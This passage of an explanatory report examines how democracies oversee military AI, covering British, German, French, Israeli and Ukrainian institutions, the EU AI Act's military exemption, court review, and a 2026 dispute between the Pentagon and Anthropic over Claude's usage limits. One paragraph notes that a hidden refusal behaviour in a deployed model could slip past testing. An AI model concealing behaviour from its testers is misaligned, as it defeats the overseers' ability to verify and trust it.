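The British Ministry of Defence published its internal rulebook on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so it applies to a program that ranks targets on a headquarters server. That breadth is an advantage over the American directive. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and update the assessment for as long as the system is in use.

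The ministry can amend these rules or grant exceptions without asking Parliament. The ministry publishes the rules but not the assessments of particular systems, so outsiders can see what a team should have examined but not what it found.

British parliamentary committees can question ministers and publish reports, to which the government normally replies within two months. In 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons urged the government to adopt an operational definition of an autonomous weapon system, arguing that such weapons could not be regulated without one. The government refused, saying a definition might hamper British policy and the international talks. In January 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee reported a gap between what the Ministry of Defence said about AI and what it was doing, and thought the ministry lacked digital skills. Both committees did careful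 work with a handful of staff, but neither had the power to make the ministry act on its findings.

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, for which the government announced over £1 billion. It is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services, so that a drone flown by one might find a target for a missile fired by another. Parliament votes on the defence budget as a whole, not on the web's software. It also has no legal right to approve combat. By convention the government lets the Commons debate a military operation beforehand, except in emergencies. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered air strikes in Syria without waiting for a vote.

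British oversight is weakest on information about what strikes do. Britain says that its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria killed or injured thousands of fighters, but it acknowledges only one civilian death. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, considers this implausible and criticises the ministry for lacking a proper system to look for and record such deaths. The critics have a strong case. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated coalition strikes on the ground in Iraq and found that one in five of those they examined had killed civilians. Britain was part of that coalition. Their sample was not limited to British strikes, so it can't give a British figure, but if the British rate were anywhere near one in five, more than one civilian would have died.

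This will also make the targeting web harder to correct, because a ministry that has counted only one civilian death has almost no data for checking its software's estimates of civilian harm.

### Germany's vetoes and France's advice

German members of parliament have more formal power over military AI than their British or French colleagues. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that armed missions abroad need the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government submits a mandate that specifies the area, the duration and the number of troops. The Bundestag can accept or reject it, and can later call the troops home. By long-standing practice, the defence ministry also brings every arms contract worth more than €25 million to the budget committee, which is why the committee voted on the Eurofighter EK.

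The Bundestag's power to withhold approval delayed Germany's first armed drones by more than three years. In 2018, parliament approved the lease of Israeli Heron TP drones, but without weapons, because the governing parties had agreed to hold a legal and ethical debate first. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, a governing party, judged the debate insufficient and withheld their consent. The budget committee approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine.

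Supporters of armed drones say the delay caused by the veto left German soldiers without protection that the drones could have given them, and they may be right. Opponents can answer that the delay led to a public discussion of rules for using the drones before anyone used them, which no other country on this list has had about a comparable system.

The Bundestag's budget committee can veto defence contracts above €25 million, but a system's AI can change after the committee has approved it. Suppose the committee approves a jammer whose software can only recommend a response, and two years later the supplier delivers a €3 million update that lets it respond without an operator's approval. The update would not need a new vote because it costs less than €25 million. When approving a contract, the committee could require the ministry to report any change in what the software may do without human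 approval, whatever the change costs.

Germany also has a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, to whom any soldier can write directly without going through superiors. An analyst who thinks a unit approves targets too quickly could report this to the commissioner. The Bundestag's defence committee can also turn itself into a committee of inquiry with the power to summon witnesses. It did so after a German colonel in Kunduz ordered an air strike in September 2009 on two fuel tankers that Taliban fighters had seized. The strike killed many civilians who had come to collect fuel. By the time the inquiry began, the minister responsible, Franz Josef Jung, had resigned from the cabinet, and his successor had dismissed the country's top general and a senior official for allegedly withholding information.

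In France, the president decides on military operations. The government has to inform parliament within three days and needs its approval only if an operation lasts longer than four months, by which time most air campaigns have done much of their damage.

France's distinctive institution is its defence ethics committee, which the armed forces minister set up in 2020 with members from the military, universities, medicine and the law. In an opinion published in 2021, the committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons. It accepted weapons that perform some functions alone, provided that people keep command and the software can't alter its own mission or rules. The opinion is one of the more precise official European texts on the subject, and engineers can turn parts of it directly into requirements.

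It is less clear whether the committee could stop anything, because it only advises the minister, who is free to ignore it. The minister of the time had already said that France would not build fully autonomous killing machines, so the opinion gave reasons for an existing policy. An opinion against a programme that the ministry wants and has paid for would be a better test of the committee's influence.

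### Oversight during a war

Israel and Ukraine have had to oversee military AI while fighting. A committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, oversees defence, but its subcommittees examine sensitive matters behind closed doors. The state comptroller may audit the army. Journalists must submit articles on security matters to a military censor, who according to +972 Magazine blocked 1,635 articles in 2024 and altered parts of 6,265 more. Even so, the public learned about the Lavender targeting tool from serving and former officers, whose accounts an Israeli outlet published. The army explained its targeting tools after the leak.

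Leaks are a poor substitute for official reporting because they depend on who feels compelled by conscience to disclose information, and when. But these leaks forced an official answer within a day, and no Israeli institution is known to have published anything comparable on its own initiative.

The Israeli army's chief lawyer, the Military Advocate General, advises it on targeting law and also decides whether to prosecute soldiers. Combining the roles has a practical benefit, because a prosecutor who knows the operations will understand the case files. But if the lawyer's own department approved a rule on acceptable civilian deaths, it would have to question its own advice when investigating strikes under that rule. A government-appointed commission under the former judge Jacob Turkel pointed to this kind of problem in 2013 and recommended changes to make the prosecution more independent.

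Ukraine's parliament still sits and passes budgets, although martial law prevents national elections. Wartime oversight there works better for spending than for targeting. In January 2023, a journalist revealed that the defence ministry was paying inflated prices for soldiers' food. Within weeks a deputy minister had resigned, and parliament passed a law that made the ministry publish prices for goods other than weapons. The defence minister lost his post that September.

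Nothing like this has happened over AI. Ukrainians know that their country is testing systems that select their own targets in occupied Crimea because Mykhailo Fedorov chose to mention it, and no public body has reported on how the systems performed. People outside the military can check a food contract against the price of eggs in a shop, but they can't check a drone's mistakes behind the front. Ukrainian units give engineers very quick feedback on what fails, which must improve the drones. But when a drone hits a civilian's van, the strike destroys the drone and the evidence, and a unit will complain about that much less readily than about a drone that misses a tank.

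### The military exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the world's most extensive law on AI, but it largely excludes armed forces. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. Lawmakers justified the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force.

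The important word is "exclusively". A few cases show where it draws the line.

- A company builds a program only to rank targets for an army. The Act does not apply.
- A company sells the same image-recognition model to farmers and to an army. The Act applies to the company as seller, but not to the army's use of the model in war.
- An army lends its drone-surveillance software to the police for crowd control. The Act applies to that use, because it is no longer military.

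A general language model on the open market also has to meet the Act's rules for such models, even if an army is among the customers. Military systems can therefore benefit indirectly from some civilian safeguards, such as the documentation that the supplier has to write anyway. These safeguards no longer apply once the army adapts the model for targeting, which is when the risk to life begins.

The treaty argument for the AI Act's military exemption is legally sound, but the argument that international law is more suitable is only half convincing. International law governs what an attacker may do, while the AI Act covers what a developer must test, record and disclose. The treaties on war contain almost nothing on those matters beyond the duty to review new weapons, which many states neglect. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI doesn't fill the gap, because it also excludes national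 defence.

National rules such as JSP 936 partly fill this gap. NATO adopted six principles for responsible use of AI in 2021, including traceability and reliability, but cannot enforce them on members. The EU has had more effect through funding. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund bars the fund from paying for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people, with an exception for early-warning systems and countermeasures for defence. A member state can still build such a weapon with its own money, but multinational consortia that want EU support have to design their projects to meet the condition from the first proposal. An obvious extension would be to make the fund's payments for decision-support software depend on published test standards.

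### What courts can review

Courts depend less on a government's goodwill than other overseers do, because they can order it to hand over documents or pay damages. They rarely issue such orders over air strikes. In 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the United States linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owner denied any connection and sued. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide whether the target had been a mistake, because it held that judging the president's reasons for a military strike was a political question. A claim that software had misidentified a building would very likely fail the same way. A victim could not rely on NSPM-11 either, because it expressly creates no rights enforceable in court.

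French administrative courts refuse to review decisions to send forces into combat, which they treat as acts of government. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that families of victims of the Kunduz airstrike could not claim damages under the ordinary law on official liability, because that law does not cover combat abroad. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights considered only whether Germany had investigated the strike properly, and found that it had.

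Judges have been more willing to intervene when the dispute concerned preparation or records. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed families of soldiers killed in Iraq to take the Ministry of Defence to trial. Some had lost relatives when one British tank fired on another, and they argued that the ministry should have bought equipment to identify friendly vehicles and trained crews better in recognition. The court said judges should leave alone decisions made in the heat of battle, but it treated decisions made far from battle differently. It did not find the ministry negligent. A family could use the same argument if the ministry bought a vision model without testing it on allied vehicles, because that decision is also made far from battle.

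A district court in The Hague went further in 2022. It ruled that Dutch forces had acted unlawfully in 2007 when they bombed a walled farm compound in the Afghan district of Chora and killed civilians from one family. The court based its ruling on the state's failure to show enough information to justify treating the compound as a military target, and did not claim to know better than the commander. By the same reasoning, a government defending a strike that relied on AI would need more than a list of targets with scores. It would need records such as the images, the alerts and the officer's reasons.

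Israel's Supreme Court is unusual in having ruled on a targeting policy as a whole. Its 2006 judgment on targeted killings requires well-verified information about each person targeted, forbids a killing if an arrest is feasible, and requires an independent investigation afterwards. These conditions still bind the army, but the court learns whether officers follow them only if a case about a particular strike reaches it with usable evidence. Few such cases have reached it during the war in Gaza.

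### Secrecy as a need and as a shield

Governments usually respond to requests for such evidence by saying that an enemy could exploit it, often with good reason. If a force admitted that its vision model fails on vehicles under white netting, opposing armies would cover their vehicles with it. The thresholds at which a jammer reacts are just as sensitive, and so are the features that raise a person's score in a program like Lavender, because a militant who knew those features could avoid them.

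Other facts would be of hardly any use to an enemy. Suppose a ministry reported that its reviewers examined 10,000 proposed targets last year, refused 300 and spent a median of six minutes on each. This would not help an opponent hide a launcher, but it would let a member of parliament ask why the refusal rate had halved since the year before. The same is true of how many civilians a force believes it has killed, how many posts in its testing office are vacant, and when somebody last rechecked its target database. Such facts do make good propaganda, which is the strongest objection to publishing them. But that propaganda exploits the public's judgment of the facts, and in a democracy the public is supposed to be able to judge them.

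A useful way to sort requests is therefore by what an opponent could do with the answer. By this standard, keeping the Pentagon's targeting doctrine unpublished is hard to defend, because officials did not classify it and had put earlier editions online, sometimes after requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Some of the findings on Minab, such as the names of intelligence databases, may need protection, but the age of the record for the school does not.

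Some secrecy results from habit rather than from security needs or a wish to avoid scrutiny. According to an internal Pentagon memo reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), outdated procedures for classifying and releasing documents cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's own work. The Pentagon plans to address this by using AI to help manage classification. This could speed up the release of harmless documents, but if engineers train the software on decisions that officials now regard as wrong, it could repeat past over-caution much faster.

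The usual compromise between secrecy and public scrutiny is a closed committee, where legislators with security clearance see the secret material and tell the public whether they are satisfied. This works for error rates and rules on civilian harm, but members who learn something alarming may be unable to say so, so briefing critics can be an effective way to silence them. Members also can't judge the quality of a test if they see a page of results for an hour, without staff or notes. A committee would need a few cleared specialists of its own, with the right to rerun a test on data they choose. It would also need a rule that lets it publish totals and conclusions unless the ministry can name the specific harm that publication would cause.

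The table compares the six states as of early December 2026. It covers AI in targeting and related uses. The entries on expertise are the least certain because parliaments publish little about their technical staff.

| State | Information | Expertise | Power to stop or change | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed public audits, but doctrine and Minab findings unpublished | Strong auditors; testing office badly depleted | Congress controls money and law; the 2027 clauses are unsettled | Hearings and budget cuts; rarely reach individuals |
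| United Kingdom | Public rules, secret assessments, almost no record of civilian harm | Capable committees with few staff | Ministers decide; votes on combat only by convention | Government must reply to criticism but can reject it |
| Germany | Committees see mandates and large contracts, partly in secret | Commissioner and budget specialists; little known on AI | Bundestag can veto missions and large purchases, not software updates | Inquiries with witnesses; officials have lost their posts |
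| France | Ethics opinions public, operations mostly not | Broad ethics committee that the minister appoints | Vote on operations only after four months; ethics advice not binding | Mainly political |
| Israel | Closed sessions and censorship; much known only from leaks | Mostly inside the army | Supreme Court can set legal conditions; no known parliamentary veto of a targeting tool | Army's chief legal adviser also decides on prosecutions |
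| Ukraine | Little on AI beyond what officials choose to reveal | Mostly in units and companies | Parliament sits and votes on budgets, without elections | Real for corruption; none known for AI errors |

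## Whether suppliers may limit military use of their AI

Parliaments and auditors struggle to find out how military AI works. The companies that build it know more, and they can write limits on its use into their contracts. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have spent most of 2026 disputing two such limits. Their dispute raises the question of who may restrict how a democracy's forces use a privately built model: the elected government, the legislature or the company.

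### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, their terms of use allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails and memos. The terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits. While these limits were in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

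That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not foresee what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

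At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to lift its limits on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because the first makes sense only if Claude is too dangerous to use and the second only if it is essential.

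Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said his exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Its forces went on to use Claude in the war with Iran. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though the government later conceded that this order had no statutory basis. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

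The Pentagon's most serious complaint concerned a December 2025 meeting at which, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander could stop to make that call with a missile on its way. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company didn't object to that use.

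### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin ruled in California on 27 August that one designation was illegal. That designation relied on Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she held that open disagreement about contract terms is not sabotage or subversion. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

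The second law, Section 4713, is broader because it covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under this law while it considered the case. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against judicial interference in an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

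On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority considers training a model not to perform certain tasks to be manipulating it, whatever the motive. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system that used Claude. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would limit "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, because otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful terms that the government dislikes.

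The courts also disagreed about the motive. Lin thought the blacklisting was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court attributed it to the contract dispute. Michael's memo justifying the designation partly supports both views, since it cites the company's terms of service and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The appeals court accepted a narrower danger than officials first described. Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government abandoned the claim that the company could manipulate a deployed model. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training and on possible updates. In California, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that a deployed model stays the same and that the Pentagon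 tests every new one. A hidden refusal could still get past those tests, because finding rare behaviour takes thousands of trials. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, which is a reason to test all of them better.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. The ruling does not require any company to sell its AI for all lawful uses, and it does not decide whether Claude would be safe in an autonomous weapon. National Law Review adds that contractors cannot be sure whether they may keep Claude in their accounting software, for example. It also warns that the ruling could apply to a supplier merely because the supplier can cut off customers who don't pay.

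On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a limited basis for a forecast.

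Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", as quoted in a partisan repost, Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. He may have meant older terms, since the California record shows the company objecting to only two uses.

### The supplier clauses in NSPM-11

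While the lawsuits continued, Trump wrote much of the Pentagon's position into NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Under section 2(c), companies must not be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in service without the government's knowledge and approval. Section 3(b) concerns ending contracts, and Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum requires agencies to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

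The rule against "kill switches", as Nguyen calls them, is easy to defend. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, so a businessman had the final say over a military operation. Section 2(c) should also stop a supplier from quietly replacing a tested model with a worse one. However, a supplier that finds a dangerous fault would need permission to fix it, which would cause some delay. Anthropic could probably have accepted this clause without giving up much, because it couldn't alter Claude on the Pentagon's systems anyway.

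The rule on ending contracts is more troubling because it applies to what a company permits, even if the company has no technical control. Suppose a supplier finds that its vision model confuses ambulances with army trucks at night, and forbids night-time targeting until the next version. If agencies count this as limiting government use, a supplier that reports several such faults could lose its contracts, and its competitors would learn not to report theirs. Agencies could avoid this by treating a limit backed by test results as a safety warning.

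### What other companies accepted

Hegseth's January order made "any lawful use" the standard term for AI contracts. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information said it had obtained.

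Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, so his verdict warrants some caution. Still, a limit that only repeats Pentagon policy is weaker than an independent one. If OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on current policy, the Pentagon could loosen it by rewriting Directive 3000.09, without asking the company. Hegseth's claim that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns is hard to reconcile with Altman's account, unless those vendors raised them only after the February meeting.

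### Nobody elected the company

Hegseth's remark about unelected executives contains a serious argument. Voters can remove a government that misuses the army, but they can't remove Amodei. If his company decides which lawful operations its software may support, it restricts a power that belongs to elected officials. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) adds that forces face operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

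But a company that declines to sell something doesn't command anyone. By Hegseth's own account, the Pentagon had many vendors to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The democratic argument against supplier limits gets stronger as the number of suppliers falls, because if only one company made a usable model, its refusal would amount to a veto.

Allowing "all lawful uses" also gives the executive more discretion than this argument supports. American courts rarely review military strikes, so in practice the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful. Elections are a particularly weak check on secret surveillance, because voters can't punish a government for something they don't know about.

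### The seller's freedom and the maker's knowledge

Defenders of company limits say that nobody has to sell to an army, so a company may sell for some purposes and not others. The Pentagon could object that a partial sale creates a dependence that a refusal doesn't. An army that plans around a model and then learns that it may not use the model for a crucial task is worse off than one that never bought it. This is a good objection to limits added mid-contract, but Anthropic's two limits had been there from the start.

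In practice, only a rich company can easily afford to limit military use of its AI. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, yet investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A small drone company whose only customer is the Pentagon would have had to give in.

The maker's knowledge of the model is a better reason for limits. Amodei wrote that his proposals came from understanding Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the military. This supports a limit on autonomous weapons, at least until tests show that the model is reliable enough. It supports the limit on surveillance less well, because Amodei was also arguing there that the law was out of date, and engineers have no special authority on that question. The maker's knowledge is also incomplete, since Anthropic knew how Claude tends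 to fail but couldn't see how the Pentagon used it. The Pentagon knew how it used Claude but not how Claude tends to fail.

Congress is better placed than the company or the Pentagon to settle both limits, and Nguyen also thinks it should set them. Its members can hear about the company's test results and the Pentagon's needs in closed sessions, and voters can remove them from office. A statute would also bind every supplier, so no company would lose business by being careful. But Congress is slow, and its clauses on autonomous weapons are not yet law.

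Until it acts, companies should be free to write limits into a contract before the sale, provided they back technical limits with evidence and keep no means of stopping an operation. A government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere, but it has no good reason to forbid its contractors from working with the company on unrelated projects, as Hegseth tried to do.

### Helsing chooses its customers

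Helsing, the German company behind the AI pilot Centaur, limits who may buy its technology. It says it develops AI to protect democracies and sells only to democratic governments, whose own laws determine how they use it. This policy avoids most of the objection that suppliers should not overrule elected governments, since Helsing does not overrule a government it has accepted as a customer. But it protects less than limits on use would, because it doesn't stop a democracy from using Centaur in a way that Helsing's engineers consider unsafe.

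Someone at Helsing still has to decide which states qualify. If the company required Freedom House's "Free" rating, it would have to turn away Ukraine, which it has supplied with drones. If it required the Economist Intelligence Unit's top category, it couldn't sell to the United States.

A customer can also stop being a democracy after the sale. The table shows how each kind of term would fare.

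| Term | Who can loosen it | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|
| All lawful uses | Legislators, or officials who reinterpret the law | The new government's interpretation applies at once |
| Limits that repeat current policy | The department that wrote the policy | They last until the policy changes |
| Anthropic's two limits | The company and the department together | They stay in the contract, but the company can't detect a breach |
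| Helsing's choice of customers | Helsing | Systems already delivered keep working |

Suppose a democracy buys 50 of Helsing's CA-1 jets, and ten years later its government dismisses the judges and closes opposition newspapers. Helsing can refuse to sell more jets and stop updating the software. Without updates, the jets will become less effective against a foreign army that keeps reprogramming its radars, but not against the country's own citizens, who have no radars.

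A remote kill switch would let a manufacturer ground jets it had sold to a country that later stopped being a democracy, but few air forces would buy a jet with such a switch, and an enemy might learn to use it. Export licences are a more democratic safeguard because an elected government would decide when to cut off the buyer. Germany already controls arms exports, so its government could require a new licence for each delivery of updates and spare parts, though this would cut off the buyer only gradually.

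## Whether democracies should accept limits their adversaries may reject

Export licences, contract terms and parliamentary votes restrain democracies and their suppliers, but not Russia or China. If an adversary lets software choose targets unchecked, a democracy that keeps its own checks may be at a disadvantage.

Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties towards civilians, so a party to the protocol can't ignore proportionality because its enemy does. The open question is whether democracies should also accept limits that go further than existing law, such as a minimum time for checking a target or a ban on certain autonomous weapons.

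### The argument from democratic legitimacy

Armed forces in a democracy act in the name of its citizens, so the government must be able to justify its use of force to them. It can do so only if someone can explain why the forces attacked each target. Some AI-assisted decisions come too quickly for anyone to explain, so a democracy must give up some speed.

In *Can Europe hold the line of liberal democracies?*, the Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo calls war "the ultimate test of liberal democratic values", because a society's willingness to violate its values in self-defence reveals how deeply it holds them. She wants Europe to build these values into its digital defences from the start and to refuse to copy states that are abandoning them. She also warns against confusing bureaucracy with regulation. A ministry could, for example, shorten its purchasing forms and still test systems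 just as thoroughly.

Having to justify a policy to citizens offers less protection than it seems to, because most of the people a mistaken strike would kill are foreigners who can't vote. An angry electorate might accept a policy that kills many of them. A policy therefore needs to be lawful as well as democratically approved.

Citizens don't need an explanation of every engagement. A navy can justify a ship's automatic gun by explaining when crews switch it on, what it fires at and how often it has hit the wrong thing. But if an army works from a list of named people and kills a man because a program gave him a score of 80, its explanation has to include the evidence about him.

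The weakest step in the argument is the one from explanation to speed. A jammer may choose its response in a thousandth of a second, and engineers can still reconstruct the choice from a good recording, while a program that takes all night to rank suspects may produce a list that nobody can explain. The argument therefore supports slowing down only where a person has to examine the particular target. Elsewhere it supports testing and record-keeping, which hardly slow an operation.

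Another democratic argument for limits is that soldiers may refuse to fight. A government that wants to wage an unpopular war has to persuade them to take part, and it needs less of their consent if it relies on machines. Supporters of military AI can reply that engineers could make software block an attack on a hospital that a vengeful soldier would carry out. But that safeguard would not replace the check soldiers provide when they refuse to take part in a war they consider unjust.

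### The argument from military competition

Koch, the Fraunhofer researcher who proposed the ethics demonstrator for FCAS, also writes that democracies must be able to defend themselves "at machine speed" if necessary. He thinks the ability to decide very quickly can determine whether a mission succeeds.

The case against restraint is that an adversary who decides faster can destroy a democracy's forces before they respond. Human checks take time, so a democracy that insists on them may lose. If it loses to an authoritarian invader, the victor will abolish the parliament, courts and free press that the checks were supposed to serve. In that case, dropping the checks would protect democratic values better than keeping them.

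The danger to democracy is real for Ukraine. It was much smaller for the United States in its war with Iran, because Washington chose when to attack and Iran could not have overthrown the American government. Democracies can also lose wars and remain democracies, as the United States did after Vietnam. This danger may justify exceptional risks for a state fighting for its existence, but it doesn't justify them for every democracy in every war.

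Faster targeting can mean deciding about one target sooner or deciding about more targets in a day. An army can decide about more targets by adding reviewers, without shortening any check, but extra reviewers can't help a crew that has ten seconds to respond to a missile. A commander therefore has to choose between speed and a careful check only when a decision is urgent.

### Where seconds matter

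Air defence and self-protection jamming are the clearest urgent cases, because the crew can often only set limits beforehand and let the system act. Even in these cases, weak supervision can harm the force using the system, as in the Patriot accidents of 2003.

Militaries can sometimes act quickly and still have a person choose the target. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones that carry out much of an attack on an incoming Shahed-type drone by themselves, in one of the fastest parts of the war. According to Outlook India, which reported the ministry's own account, an operator still selects the target and gives the command to engage it.

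Jamming also pushes armies towards autonomy, but a drone that has lost its link can navigate by camera and still attack only a target that an operator has already approved.

For a planned strike on a building, like the one at Minab, faster approval often gains nothing. If an aircraft needs two hours to reach the target, staff can spend half an hour during the flight checking the latest images.

Mobile targets lie between these extremes. Suppose software labels 100 parked trucks as rocket launchers, but ten are farm trucks. Half of the trucks still parked drive away every 20 minutes. A 20-second check lets about one launcher escape, while a five-minute check lets 14 escape. If the short check identifies two of the farm trucks and the long one identifies eight, the extra time spares about six farm trucks but lets 13 more launchers escape.

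A commander whose town is under fire from those launchers might reasonably choose the short check, but the long one is clearly better if the launchers can't reach anything important. The numbers are invented, but a force could get real ones from its own records of how long targets stay in place and how many errors its reviewers catch.

The public figures on targeting software, including those for Maven and the DASH experiments, cover staff numbers, planning times and the quality of plans, but not battles won or lost, so they can't be used to judge whether limits put democracies at a military disadvantage. Commanders have complained about oversight. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, said afterwards that the allies' control over targets had held him back. NATO won after 78 days without losing anyone in combat. Giving him more freedom might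 have shortened the war or broken up the coalition, and one case isn't enough to tell which. Germany's long wait for armed drones was also a real disadvantage, but it came from a political debate about buying weapons, not from checking targets.

### Whether restraint pays

Some defenders of oversight deny that it is a sacrifice. A War on the Rocks article accepts that Western forces have to match their adversaries' capabilities, but argues that restraint holds alliances together, maintains voters' support for an operation and gives democracies the authority to set international norms. In its example, a strike on an enemy commander in a crowded district would be lawful, but he is in secret ceasefire talks that his death would almost certainly end. A staff that considered only whether the strike was lawful could win the engagement but prolong the war.

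The example shows how restraint could benefit a democracy, but not how often it does. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes on them illegal. The US secretary of state disputed the report. If the report is accurate, it is some evidence that a state can lose allies' trust, and useful intelligence, by using force in ways they consider illegal.

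Access to bases also depends on politics. In March 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. But its members objected to the war itself, so better checks on targets would hardly have changed their votes. The claim that careful use of AI secures access to bases remains unproven.

The evidence on civilian deaths is better. In a 2010 study, Luke Condra and colleagues compared Afghan districts that had similar earlier trends in violence. They estimated that a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. They found no similar long-term effect in Iraq. Avoiding civilian deaths can therefore help militarily in some wars against insurgents. The result may not hold in a war between two armies, and it doesn't show that human checks on AI prevent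 civilian deaths.

Restraint can also endanger civilians, because an enemy that learns officers reject strikes near homes may park its launchers there. This is a good reason to keep the exact thresholds secret rather than abandon them.

Some limits are worth keeping whatever the adversary does. An army that rechecks old target records avoids both killing schoolchildren and wasting missiles. Other limits may be worth accepting only if both sides keep them. Suppose two armies would both be safer if neither used drones that find and attack people without an operator, but each would gain an advantage by using them, whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that states can verify is one way to resolve it.

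Agreements can be fragile when the main adversary has not joined them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states accepted the treaty banning anti-personnel mines when they felt fairly safe. In 2025 they decided to leave it, largely because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

### What the UN talks agreed in September 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted those elements on the night of 4 September.

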